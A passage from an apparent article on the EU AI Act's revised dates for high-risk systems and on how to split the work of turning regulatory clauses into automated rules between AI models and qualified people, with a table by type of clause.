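The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains this for the Annex III uses. Article 14 is in section 2, so the new dates apply to it.

By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. These standards matter for interpretation because a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The July amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

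Even when Article 14 applies, the oversight it requires may not catch a mistranslated rule. The article concerns oversight of a system in use, and a system that consistently enforces the wrong rule may show no unexpected behaviour. An overseer could watch the hiring agent all day and see it apply the company's reading of "sufficiently representative" without error. Somebody has to check that reading against the law separately, before the system starts.

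### Dividing the work by type of clause

If someone could prove a translation of a clause wrong by pointing to the text, the problem is accuracy, and better models should reduce it. If competent lawyers could defend different readings of the clause, a person has to choose one and answer for the choice. That person needs to know the relevant law, have time to read the clause, and have the authority to stop the rule from going live.

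Numbers and dates are mostly easy to check against the regulation. Anyone can see that "six months" doesn't match "six years", so human interpretation is needed mainly where the text doesn't specify something, such as how to count the days.

Recent models handle the exceptions listed in a regulation well, even nested ones. But when a model makes an exception too wide, users rarely report the mistake. A person should therefore approve each exception until the organisation has tested its model on many similar ones.

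The difficulty with cross-references is finding everything that affects a clause. Better models should find more of the relevant provisions, but they can't find an internal policy that nobody gave them, so someone who knows the organisation has to confirm that nothing is missing.

Choosing a threshold for a vague standard shifts costs and risks from some people to others. A model can set out the possible readings, but the organisation has to choose between them.

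Laws may conflict in a way that leaves no lawful action, for example when one country requires a company to disclose a record and another forbids it. A model or solver may detect the conflict, but only someone with authority can accept the legal risk, stop the activity or ask a regulator.

| Type of clause | What a model may draft | What a qualified person must decide | What record to keep | Could better models change this row? |
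|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or date | The value, unit and comparison, with tests just above and below the limit | How to fill gaps, such as when a deadline starts | Source passage, unit, test results and any gap filled | Yes. Spot checks could replace full review, except for gaps |
| Listed exception | Each exception, with a test for every condition | Whether each exception is as wide as the law allows and no wider | Source passage, tests and the approver's name | Yes. Review could shrink as tested accuracy improves |
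| Cross-reference | A list of connected provisions, with their current text | Whether the list is complete and which provisions apply | Links, version dates and provisions left out, with reasons | Partly. Models could find more, but not documents they lack |
| Vague standard | Several readings, the argument for each and cases that separate them | Which reading to enforce and which cases need individual judgment | Chosen and rejected readings, reasons, the decision-maker's name and a review date | Only the drafting. A person still has to choose |
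| Conflict between laws | A description of the conflict and the actions it affects | Which law to follow, or whether to stop and ask a regulator or court | Legal advice, the decision, who accepted the risk and any reply from a regulator | Only the detection. A person still has to decide |
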